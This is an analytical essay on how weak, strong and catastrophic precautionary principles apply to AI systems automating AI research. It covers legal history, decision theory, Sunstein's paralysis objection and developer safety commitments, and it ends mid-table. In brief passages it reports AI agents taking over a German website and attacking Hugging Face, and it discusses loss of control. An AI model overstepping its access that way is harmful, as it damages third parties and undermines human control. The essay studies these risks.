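# Weak, strong and catastrophic precautionary principles applied to AI acceleration

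## What does the precautionary principle say, and what AI decision is it asked to guide?

A precautionary principle is a rule about when a possible but unproven harm justifies protective action. Most people know the idea as "better safe than sorry". Since the 1970s, governments have written more exact versions into laws and treaties, mostly to deal with pollution and threats to health. These versions differ so much that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on them is titled *Precautionary Principles*, in the plural.

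The precautionary principle has recently been applied to AI acceleration. AI systems have begun to do part of the research that produces the next AI systems, which could speed up AI progress. Nobody has shown that this acceleration would end in disaster or that it would be safe, but governments still have to decide whether to hold the work back.

The case for acting before proof rests largely on hazards that governments left alone for too long. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring people who worked in it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, by which time asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom. The European Environment Agency collected fourteen such histories in *Late lessons from early warnings*. They show that waiting for proof can do great harm, but not how often early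 warnings turn out to be false, because the editors chose hazards already known to be real. The editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution but got none they could use. Some people pointed them to an American collection of about 25 such cases, and the editors offered to print the strongest half dozen. After a closer look, the people who had recommended the collection declined because they did not think the cases were robust enough.

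### From Vorsorge to Wingspread

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of foresight. Historians of the idea disagree about when it began. The European Environment Agency dates it to the 1970s, when German scientists and officials were trying to explain why forests were dying, and finds it in the German Clean Air Act of 1974. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, starts a little earlier, with the clean-air laws of the 1960s. O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, trace it to a 1930s legal tradition of "good household management", which they link to the heyday of democratic socialism, although German democracy ended in 1933. Much of the disagreement is about whether to date the general idea or the statute.

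German law allowed the state to act earlier than ordinary safety regulation did. Umweltbundesamt's *Precautionary principle* (2021), a statement by the German Environment Agency, distinguishes precaution from the older duty of danger prevention. Danger prevention applies when damage is foreseeable "with a reasonable degree of probability". Precaution applies before that, when the science is incomplete but gives cause for concern. The state can then act on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the risk has to rebut them. The state's response can range from gathering information to a ban, but it has to be proportionate. Later texts kept the original German principle's permission to act early and its limit on the response to very different degrees.

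The first international version was severe. Paragraph 11 of the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) sets stricter rules for more dangerous activities. States are to avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Where an activity is likely to pose a significant risk, its proponents have to demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and where the possible ill effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Activities that may merely disturb nature need an assessment beforehand. Taken literally, the clause about effects not fully understood would stop almost anything new. It is also hard to reconcile with the requirement in the same sentence to weigh benefits against damage, since a proponent can hardly weigh damage that nobody understands.

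Ten years later governments agreed on something much milder. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is uncertain. The commitment is narrowed further because states apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The text does not oblige a state to take any particular measure, and a state may still decline one because it costs too much.

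In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and returned to a stricter version of the principle. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only the serious or irreversible damage that Principle 15 requires, and it drops the condition that measures be cost-effective. Precautionary measures "should be taken" even if some links of cause and effect remain unproven, and the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The signatories also asked for an open and democratic process and for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action. For AI, the statement's scope matters as much as its strictness. Principle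 15 concerns only the environment, so anyone who applies it to AI argues by analogy, whereas the Wingspread participants wanted a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors", which include AI research.

Some formulations are stronger still. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes the declaration of a European conference on the protection of the seas, under which even a small doubt about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it if the worst case is serious enough. He also quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a United States Senate subcommittee in 2002 that society should prevent certain risky activities until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. The European Commission's 2000 guidance is weaker and ties precaution to examining the costs and benefits of both action and inaction.

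### Three parts that can each be changed

The philosophers Per Sandin (1999) and Neil Manson (2002) analyzed formulations like these and found the same components in them. A precautionary principle has a harm condition (what kind of damage counts), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence has to be) and a remedy (what to do in response). Together these form a conditional: if an activity threatens harm of kind H, and the evidence for the threat reaches level K, then apply remedy R.

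Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) add a fourth component in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, the force of the command, which is whether a remedy is mandatory or merely permitted. A law that permits a regulator to halt an activity is much weaker than one that requires it to.

A hypothetical rule about automated AI research shows how much each component matters: *If there is credible evidence that automated AI research could cause a catastrophe, a developer must pass an outside evaluation before continuing.* If the rule said "harm to human health" instead of "a catastrophe", it would cover a great deal of ordinary software development. If it said "any possibility" instead of "credible evidence", it would cover every developer permanently, because no amount of testing removes a bare possibility. Requiring a report instead of an evaluation would cause many opponents to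 lose interest in the rule. If "must" became "may have to", at the regulator's discretion, people would argue about the regulator instead of the principle. People who think they are arguing about whether precaution is a good idea are often arguing about one of these changes.

Sunstein reports that the law professor Richard Stewart distinguishes four precautionary principles, which differ mainly in the remedy they require. All four apply to activities that pose an uncertain threat of substantial harm.

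- Under the *nonpreclusion* principle, uncertainty does not bar regulation.
- Under the *margin of safety* principle, regulators keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects.
- Under the *best available technology* principle, operators have to use the best protective technology there is, unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.
- Under the *prohibitory* principle, the activity stops unless its supporters can show that there is no appreciable risk.

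Sunstein comments that every regulatory tool has a matching precautionary principle. One could add a principle based on disclosure, or one based on taxes.

Most of the literature nonetheless divides the principles into weak and strong versions. Under the *weak version*, lack of scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to postpone protective measures. The Rio text is the standard example. Under the *strong version*, a threat of serious harm requires protective measures even without proof, and the burden of proof usually falls on whoever creates the threat. The Wingspread text is the usual example, though it is stronger than this definition because it does not require the harm to be serious.

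Sandin and colleagues think the labels are misleading. They read the Rio text as restricting which arguments people may use in a debate, without prescribing any action. On that reading it differs from Wingspread in kind, while "weak" wrongly suggests a difference in degree. They have a point, and in practice a government can fully satisfy the weak version and still do nothing about AI, as long as its reason isn't missing proof. Sunstein, by contrast, objects that the strong version forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk.

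### Rules for acting, for weighing evidence and for procedure

Precautionary principles also differ in what they regulate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that guide action, principles about evidence and principles of procedure, and the same worry about AI has different implications under each.

The philosopher David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle is a rule for action, meaning that it specifies what to do. It requires reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. A government could use it to decide whether to restrict automated AI research, but only once someone had settled which threats are plausible and which measures are reasonable.

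A rule about evidence governs how officials interpret data but leaves the choice of policy to them. Toxicologists, for example, take the exposure level that proved acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, to set an acceptable level for people. They do this to err on the side of caution, not because they believe people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats. Scientists seeking the truth mostly guard against false positives, which are findings of danger where there is none. A regulator who wants to prevent harm may reasonably accept some false positives to avoid false negatives, which are missed dangers. An AI regulator with such a rule might treat an ambiguous safety test result as a failure.

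John Harris and Søren Holm object that someone who always gives extra weight to bad news will form a distorted picture of the world, and may do more harm than good by acting on it. The usual reply is to apply the rule only to regulatory decisions, not to science. That works better for chemicals than for AI, where the companies that develop the systems also run many of the safety tests, and the same result often has to serve both science and regulation.

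Procedural rules, such as a shifted burden of proof, settle who has to show what, and to whom, before a decision. Defenders of the shift want developers to prove safety up to some threshold, not with certainty, as critics often assume, which nobody could do. As Sunstein remarks of the Wingspread text, everything depends on where that threshold lies. One good argument for the shift has little to do with caution as such. When an activity counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, the company running it has a reason not to look too hard for dangers. Requiring the company to make a case for safety gives it a reason to find out. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for many industrial chemicals, because AI developers hold most of the relevant information.

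### Choosing with and without probabilities

The underlying problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the result is in doubt. Decision theorists sort situations by what the chooser knows.

Under *risk*, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a roulette player does. Under *uncertainty*, she knows the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. For example, a new food additive may or may not cause cancer in people, and nobody has yet run the studies. Under *ignorance*, she doesn't know all the possible outcomes. Companies started making CFCs in the 1930s, but until the 1970s nobody suspected that they might damage the ozone layer.

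When probabilities are available, the standard rule is to maximise *expected utility*. The chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. If money measures value, a one-in-ten chance of winning £50 is worth £5, so a £4 ticket is worth buying.

*Maximin* needs no probabilities. The chooser looks at the worst outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A traveller who follows it buys full insurance however safe the trip, since the worst case without insurance is worse than the worst case with it. Maximin looks like a natural way to make precaution exact, and many authors have read the principle that way. An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difficulty:

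| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

The worst outcome is 6 under A and 5 under B, so maximin selects A. Compared with B, A yields 8 points less in the first scenario and 1 point more in the second. If the first scenario has a probability of 99%, the expected utility is 6.99 for A and 14.90 for B, so preferring A looks absurd. B has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of the first scenario is greater than one in nine.

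If the bad outcome of B is a catastrophe, worth −1,000 instead of 5, maximin still selects A, and this time few people would object. Expected utility can also select A, but the choice is now very sensitive to the probability of catastrophe. At 1%, A has the higher expected utility, 6.99 against 4.85. At 0.5%, B does, with about 9.9 against 7. A government that follows expected utility would have to know which probability is right, and nobody knows that for a technology without a track record. This makes a rule that works without probabilities attractive. But because maximin gives such poor advice in the first table, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts it only under four conditions, adapted from John Rawls.

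### The decision about automated AI research

People build a new AI model by proposing changes, writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and interpreting the results. An AI system that can do part of this work lets the same staff finish sooner. The new model is better at research than the last one, so it can take over more of the work, and the following model takes even less time to build.

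Several constraints work against this acceleration. Experiments take time and chips however clever the experimenter is, the easier discoveries get used up, and somebody has to check the output. Whether progress runs away or levels off depends on how strongly gains in AI feed back into AI research, which Cunningham and others examined in a September 2026 paper. In an idealised case, each gain in AI ability speeds up research enough to bring a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is one half, the gains add up to twice the first one (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress keeps building until something outside the loop, such as chips or electricity, runs short. A modest error in estimating *r* can therefore lead a forecaster to mistake unprecedented progress for a useful productivity gain, or the reverse.

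Current measurements come mainly from AI developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude was leading, so the figure is the company's assessment of its own product. Anthropic also found no sustained twofold speed-up.

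The two findings are compatible. If 26% of a chain of work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35. To double the speed, work that had taken half the time would have to take none. Work that Claude leads still takes some time. A precautionary argument has to rely more on the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months than on any acceleration already achieved, and six months of growth is weak evidence of where the rise will stop.

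The fear is that AI systems will improve faster than anyone can test them, and that people will build one they cannot control before they know how to recognize such a system. A government that takes this fear seriously has four broad options.

- **Continue.** Developers automate as much of their research as they like, within existing law.
- **Restrict alone.** The government slows or limits automated AI research on its own territory, whatever other states do. The measure might be a reporting duty, a test that a developer must pass before going further, or a complete halt.
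- **Restrict jointly.** Several governments adopt limits together. In a *conditional restriction*, each government's limit takes effect only if its rival verifiably adopts the limit too.
- **Add safeguards without slowing.** The government pays for safety research, helps developers to protect their models from theft, or places its own evaluators inside the companies, and leaves the pace of research alone.

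Stewart's four principles support different options on this list. The nonpreclusion principle allows all of them. A margin of safety would cap the share of research done by AI systems at a level where evaluators have found no problems. A best-technology rule could require safeguards without a slowdown, if the best safeguards were quick to apply. The prohibitory principle leads to a halt, though it does not settle whether one country should halt alone.

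Precaution is easiest to defend when it would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow recommended taking the handle off the Broad Street water pump because he suspected its water was spreading cholera. His evidence fell well short of proof, but the European Environment Agency points out that if he had been wrong, the result would have been some angry and inconvenienced citizens. A mistaken halt to automated AI research, by contrast, could delay medical discoveries that would have saved lives, and if only one country halted, a rival state could pull ahead and take the same risks with less care.

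## Does the weak version require a government to act?

As the Rio text shows, the weak version only removes one excuse for inaction. This is still useful, because officials have long relied on that excuse and people now use it about AI. But the weak version gives a government little help in deciding whether to slow down automated AI research.

### What the Rio wording rules out

Principle 15 applies where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Either is enough, so serious harm counts even if people could later repair it. Irreversible harm is listed separately for a reason the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who may learn more later should put extra value on options she can still reverse.

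Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Going ahead brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and irreversible harm of 6 if it is dangerous, so going ahead now is worth 2 on average. If waiting a year loses 1 but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 4 on average, because the government gets 9 in the safe case and loses only 1 in the dangerous one, where it doesn't go ahead. If the year reveals nothing and the government then goes ahead anyway, waiting is worth only 1. Delay is therefore worthwhile when somebody learns something from it. But waiting can also do irreversible harm. Greenhouse gases build up while governments study them, and a lead that a rival gains during a pause may be just as hard to undo.

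The next phrase, "lack of full scientific certainty", rules out fewer reasons than it seems to. A minister may not give "nobody has proved that this is dangerous" as a reason, but she may say "our scientists put the chance at one in a million", because that relies on an estimate and not on the absence of proof. The Rio text also sets no minimum for how good the evidence has to be before something counts as a threat.

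Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, lack of certainty "shall not be used as a reason" for delay. Sandin and colleagues take this as a limit on which arguments may be used. A cabinet might have three reasons for leaving automated AI research alone: nobody has proved the danger, restriction would cost too much, and a rival would take the lead. Principle 15 rules out the first reason, but the cabinet can still leave the research alone if it believes the other two. The weak version therefore changes the decision only when lack of proof was the deciding reason.

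Finally, the text protects only "cost-effective" measures from delay. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) insist that this does not mean measures that pass a cost-benefit test, which compares the benefits of reaching a goal with the costs. Cost-effectiveness, in the sense they take from Sunstein, means reaching a given goal as cheaply as possible. They are right about the distinction, but it doesn't help much here, because somebody still has to choose the goal. If the goal is to know how far companies have automated their research, a reporting duty may be the cheapest way to reach it. If the goal is to make sure that no AI system builds a more capable successor, a halt may be the cheapest way, even if it is ruinous. The Rio text doesn't specify which goal to pursue, so a government has to weigh each goal's benefits against its costs, as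 it would have done without the principle.

### Does anyone really demand proof?

Sunstein considers the weak version trivial. He argues that everyone already complies with it, since nobody demands full certainty before acting. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon reads the weak version as permission to take precautions, and points out that people could comply with it forever without taking any.

McKinnon is right, but her point shows only that the weak version is an incomplete guide to action. Sunstein's objection is a claim about how officials behave, and the record on asbestos counts against it. According to the European Environment Agency's chronology, the British Factory Department examined asbestos dust in 1911 and 1917 and both times found too little evidence to justify further action. By then Lucy Deane's warning was more than a decade old, and a French inspector had reported about 50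 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile mill. In 1930 a government medical inspector, Edward Merewether, found lung scarring in about two thirds of the longest-serving workers he examined. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, 33 years after Deane's report, but they covered only manufacturing, not the people who installed the material.

Sunstein could correctly reply that none of these officials asked for *full* certainty, only for more evidence, which is reasonable to want. This is the best defence of his objection. But an official who finds the evidence insufficient, and never says how much would be enough, can keep doing so for decades, which has the same effect as demanding certainty. The weak version is most useful against this habit, because it entitles people to ask what evidence would be enough and whether it could arrive in time.

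One industry doesn't establish a pattern, and historians of late action choose their cases because the hazard turned out to be real. The philosopher Daniel Steel therefore also looked at cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that many involved no regulation at all, and that most of the rules in the others were narrow, cheap and easy to reverse. One such rule required a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Steel thinks delay is more common than excessive precaution because an influential group often gains from an activity now, while the harm is uncertain, distant or likely to fall on somebody else. The companies that profit from faster AI research fit this description well.

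People have already cited lack of proof as a reason to delay AI regulation. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts the certain benefits of AI with the absence of any consensus that it threatens human existence, and concludes that regulation aimed at that threat should be "postponed to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". This is very close to the argument that Principle 15 forbids. But McGinnis also argues that the threat is remote and that regulation would delay extraordinary benefits, and the weak version doesn't rule out either argument. Nor does it clearly answer the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group that opposed a Californian AI safety bill on the grounds that the feared scenarios had "no basis in reality", because a denial that there is any threat has to be answered with evidence.

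Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work or do harm, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The weak version rules out waiting for conclusive evidence, but it doesn't help a government avoid a premature and useless measure.

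In one respect the dilemma is worse for AI than it was for asbestos. Asbestos stayed the same while doctors studied it, so what Merewether learned in 1930 was still true in 1960. A safety test of this year's AI model is a poor guide to next year's, so by the time regulators who wait understand a model well, it may no longer be in use.

### What this means for automated AI research

If there is some evidence of a threat, the weak version defeats the popular argument that governments should wait for proof that AI systems can drive their own improvement. To show that each gain in AI ability brings a larger one, researchers would have to watch this happen several times, and by then the systems that people were worried about would exist. Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, made the same point about climate change in 1991, when the science was less settled than it is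 now. He said that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

Once lack of proof is ruled out as an objection, few objections remain to the least burdensome measures. A government could require developers to report what share of their research AI systems carry out, how much computing power those systems use for experiments, and how much faster the work is going. It could also give outside evaluators access to check the answers, since most of the current figures come from companies rating themselves. Evaluators may leak trade secrets, and staff would have to spend time on reports, but these drawbacks are small compared with the harm in question, and a later government could quickly cancel the scheme.

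The economist Alan Randall gives a further reason to start with such measures. In his version of the principle, a remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the less evidence a government needs before adopting it. Reporting and outside access do well by this standard, and they ease the evidence dilemma by giving a government better information for deciding on stricter measures. But they protect people only if the government is prepared to act on what it learns.

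The weak version gives less support to a costly slowdown, because opponents can object without appealing to a lack of proof. They can say that a slowdown would delay useful medicines, that it wouldn't work, or that a rival would ignore it. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, applied the Rio wording to AI and found that it added no certainty to the weighing of risks and benefits. That is about right for a slowdown but too pessimistic about reporting duties, where lack of proof is one of the main objections.

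Steel gives the weak version a little more force. He reads it as excluding any decision rule that leads to inaction whenever the facts are uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so on his reading a government shouldn't rely on it when those aren't available. This would stop officials from shelving a slowdown just because they couldn't complete the calculation, but it would leave open which rule they should use instead.

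### Could the law turn it into a duty?

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have less freedom than this, because international law already obliges them to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The argument has five steps.

1. AI may cause human extinction. Scientists disagree about whether the threat is real, but nobody can rule it out.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law. It began with the environment, but states have since written it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, so it extends to AI.
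3. The principle requires states to act and does not merely permit it. In 2011, for example, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining had to respond to "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including threats from private companies and threats to people abroad. The danger need not be imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered deaths that rising seas might cause 10 to 15 years from now.
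5. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and regulate it, even without scientific agreement.

The third step goes well beyond the Rio wording, and lawyers disagree about it. The international lawyer James Crawford wrote that the principle can be read as justifying precautionary regulation, which is less than requiring it. Even this weaker reading could help a state defend AI restrictions against a trade complaint. When Canada challenged France's asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization, the Appellate Body ruled in 2001 that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists, and a state that restricted AI could use the same defence.

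The second step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst believes that the principle does bind states, but only on environmental matters. The European Court of Human Rights has required precautions at a waste site and at a reservoir near people's homes, but those cases involved a different kind of doubt. Reservoirs are known to flood, and the only question was whether this one would. With AI, as Druzin and colleagues say, scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all. A duty to guard against known hazards doesn't automatically extend to a threat whose existence is disputed.

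A later opinion from the International Court of Justice gives them only partial support. In July 2025 the court advised that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that due diligence includes precautionary measures "if necessary". But it set a stringent standard because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established", and the risk of extinction by AI is not. The court also discussed the precautionary principle separately from customary law, under the heading "Other principles". ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary by a network of environmental lawyers, describes the principle as a guide to interpreting other rules. Caroline Foster gives it more weight in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*. She stresses the court's statement that states should not "refrain from or delay" prevention because of scientific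 uncertainty, and reads the opinion as building precaution into both treaty law and custom. On either reading, precaution makes an existing duty stricter, and in that case the duty was to protect the environment.

The legal argument would therefore be stronger without its second step. The right to life is already binding and covers threats of every kind. In General Comment 36 (2019), the Human Rights Committee asks states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, so the dispute would be about whether extinction by AI is reasonably foreseeable. That depends on how good the evidence has to be, which the weak version does not specify. Opponents would also cite an older European Court test that requires a "real and immediate risk", although the court developed it for police protection of particular people.

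Even if Druzin and colleagues' argument succeeded completely, it would not settle whether to slow AI research. They leave the form of regulation open, and human rights courts usually let each state choose how to meet its obligations. A state that assessed the risks, licensed developers and supervised their work could argue that it had done its duty even if AI research did not slow.

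## Does the strong version forbid both acceleration and restriction?

Unlike the weak version, the strong version prescribes what to do. It puts the burden of proof on developers, so they would seem to have to stop automating AI research until they can show that the work is acceptable. Sunstein objects that the same reasoning forbids a government from stopping them.

### What a developer would have to prove

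Normally, a developer can continue an activity unless a regulator shows that it is dangerous. Reversing the burden of proof means the developer has to stop unless they can show that it is safe. Neither side can prove much about automated AI research at present, so whichever side bears the burden is likely to lose.

How likely a developer is to meet the burden of proof depends on the standard. The president of Friends of the Earth wanted proof that damage "will not occur", which no developer could give. Stewart's prohibitory principle is still demanding, since it requires "no appreciable risk". The standard is lower for a safety case, which engineers already use in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Airliners, for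 example, carry some risk, but people accept it because it is small and has been checked.

The word "acceptably" leaves open whose acceptance counts. Most people who die in an air crash chose to fly, but if an AI system escaped human control, most of the victims would have had no part in the decision to build it.

### Strong precaution in AI proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organization, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. This resembles Stewart's prohibitory principle but is stricter. A developer with an excellent safety case could still be prohibited from proceeding if too many scientists remained unconvinced. Public support is also a separate condition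 from safety, so the prohibition would stay if most people didn't want superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed it was safe.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described the proposal differently: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a requirement for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition could end, but under the Statement, a developer could not proceed just by having adequate safety measures.

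It is also unclear what the Statement would prohibit. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks". The introduction to the Statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" such tasks. An AI system might meet the first definition years before it met the second. Neither text mentions automated AI research. If "development" means only building the final system, a company could automate all the research that leads to it. If it means any work aimed at superintelligence, the prohibition would already cover much of what the largest AI companies do. The introduction presents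 the Statement as a way to show how many people oppose a rush, so it is a little unfair to read it as a statute, but a government that adopted it would have to settle these questions.

OpenAI has come closer to applying the strong version to AI acceleration. On 9 September 2026 it said that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would produce the next generation without people, "is not happening today" and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely" (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The president of Friends of the Earth had also written "unless and until". But OpenAI didn't specify who would have to show that the work was safe, and it limited the commitment to *fully* autonomous research. A company whose AI systems did 90% of its research under human supervision could comply without changing anything.

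Later that month OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI does not demand one before each run. It calls a safety case "an aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make one for AI as rigorous as those in aviation. The standard that the documentation has to meet is still unsettled.

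The developer would also judge its own case. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, writes that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, adds that a colleague has to write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. These checks are useful, and a veto for each reviewer is stricter than a majority vote, but all the reviewers work for a company that loses money when training stops. An outside judge would be closer to what the Wingspread participants intended, and OpenAI has asked for something similar. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety regulation, and the company wants this to include independent assessments.

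In a further proposal on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This would put the burden of proof on the developer, but they didn't say who would decide whether a developer had met it, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

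### The paralysis objection, step by step

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) defines the strong version more precisely than the Wingspread participants defined their principle. On his definition, it requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. The risk need only be minimally plausible scientifically to create a presumption in favour of stringent controls.

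One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration proposed to cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10.

1. The strong version forbids any choice that carries a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. A government's choice to regulate is one of the choices it covers.
3. Keeping the limit at 50 carries such a risk. In the worst case, more than 100 people a year would die.
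4. Cutting the limit to 10 carries such a risk too. It would cost over $200 million a year, which could itself cost lives, and higher water charges might drive people to private wells that contain more arsenic.
5. Any limit in between carries some of both risks.
6. So the strong version forbids every possible limit.
7. A rule that forbids every option can't help anyone to choose one.

Richer people tend to be healthier, so an expensive rule that makes people poorer may shorten some lives. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths. The stricter limit might save as few as six people, so it could kill more people than it saves. Sunstein stresses that researchers dispute these estimates, but they only have to be plausible for his argument to work,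 because the strong version requires no more than that of any other risk.

The figures would help an official who was allowed to compare them. A range of 6 to 100 lives saved against 4 to 29 lost leaves the answer open, but it shows which estimates to improve. The strong version as Sunstein defines it can't use the figures, because under it only the existence of a risk matters, not its size.

### The same argument about automated AI research

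Continuing with automated AI research plausibly risks a loss of control. The Business Times reports that in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. This was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that developers can't reliably contain their existing systems, and Sunstein's minimal threshold requires little more evidence than that.

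Restriction carries the same kinds of risk that he identifies for other technologies. It can block benefits. Regulators who demand long tests for new drugs protect patients from bad drugs but also deprive them of good ones, and a halt to automated AI research would likewise delay any medicines it might have produced. Restriction can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and a country that bans automated AI research may find that companies continue it in secret, out of evaluators' sight, or that a rival state takes the lead.

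Restriction also costs money and causes delays. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it tightened security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports "significant costs and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A pause can also delay the research that would make AI safer. OpenAI had to move its safety research to more secure systems, although it moved that work first.

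A November statement by OpenAI's leaders may illustrate Sunstein's point. They wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future, and called this "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. They may well be right, but we can't decide how strict the limits should be from a value that supports both building AI and limiting it.

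In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. He argued in his motion, which thezvi quotes, that the equities "could not be more one-sided". "Equities" here are the harms that each party would suffer from the court's decision. But a halt would also affect people who rely on ChatGPT, and OpenAI's competitors could keep developing their own models. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry. Such rules would at least cover competitors in the United States.

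The strong version may also forbid a government from paying for better safeguards while leaving the pace of research alone. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that safeguards can be dangerous too. They assume that AI systems will eventually fail whatever anyone does, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safeguards postpone failure, which gives the system time to become more powerful. If so, safeguards increase the expected harm, just as a climber who is certain to fall will fall further if good equipment helps her climb higher.

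The argument is valid, but its assumption that failure is certain is hard to accept. If safeguards give people time to learn how to control AI, they may prevent the failure. They may also limit the damage if it happens. Cappelen and his co-authors consider both replies and doubt that safety measures could ever be good enough. Their point that early failures can be useful while they are still small is stronger. For example, OpenAI tightened its security only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The argument is weakest against a halt, the most drastic measure, because a halt that held would keep AI systems from becoming more powerful, whereas safeguards and evaluations allow them to do so.

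Sunstein's strong version also rules out safeguards if there is a plausible chance that they would make things worse, which leaves a government with no permitted option.

### Why the strong version seems to give an answer

Many intelligent people believe that the strong version tells them what to do. Sunstein attributes this to five habits of thought that each make people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, people worry more about air travel than about heat waves because crashes come to mind more easily. During the October 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, many residents took elaborate precautions without asking how likely they were to be shot. Some of these precautions involved extra driving, which probably put the residents in more danger.

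Sunstein was writing about the environment and health. In the AI debate, most of the habits can work in both directions.

| Habit | How it could favour restriction | How it could favour acceleration |
|---|---|---|
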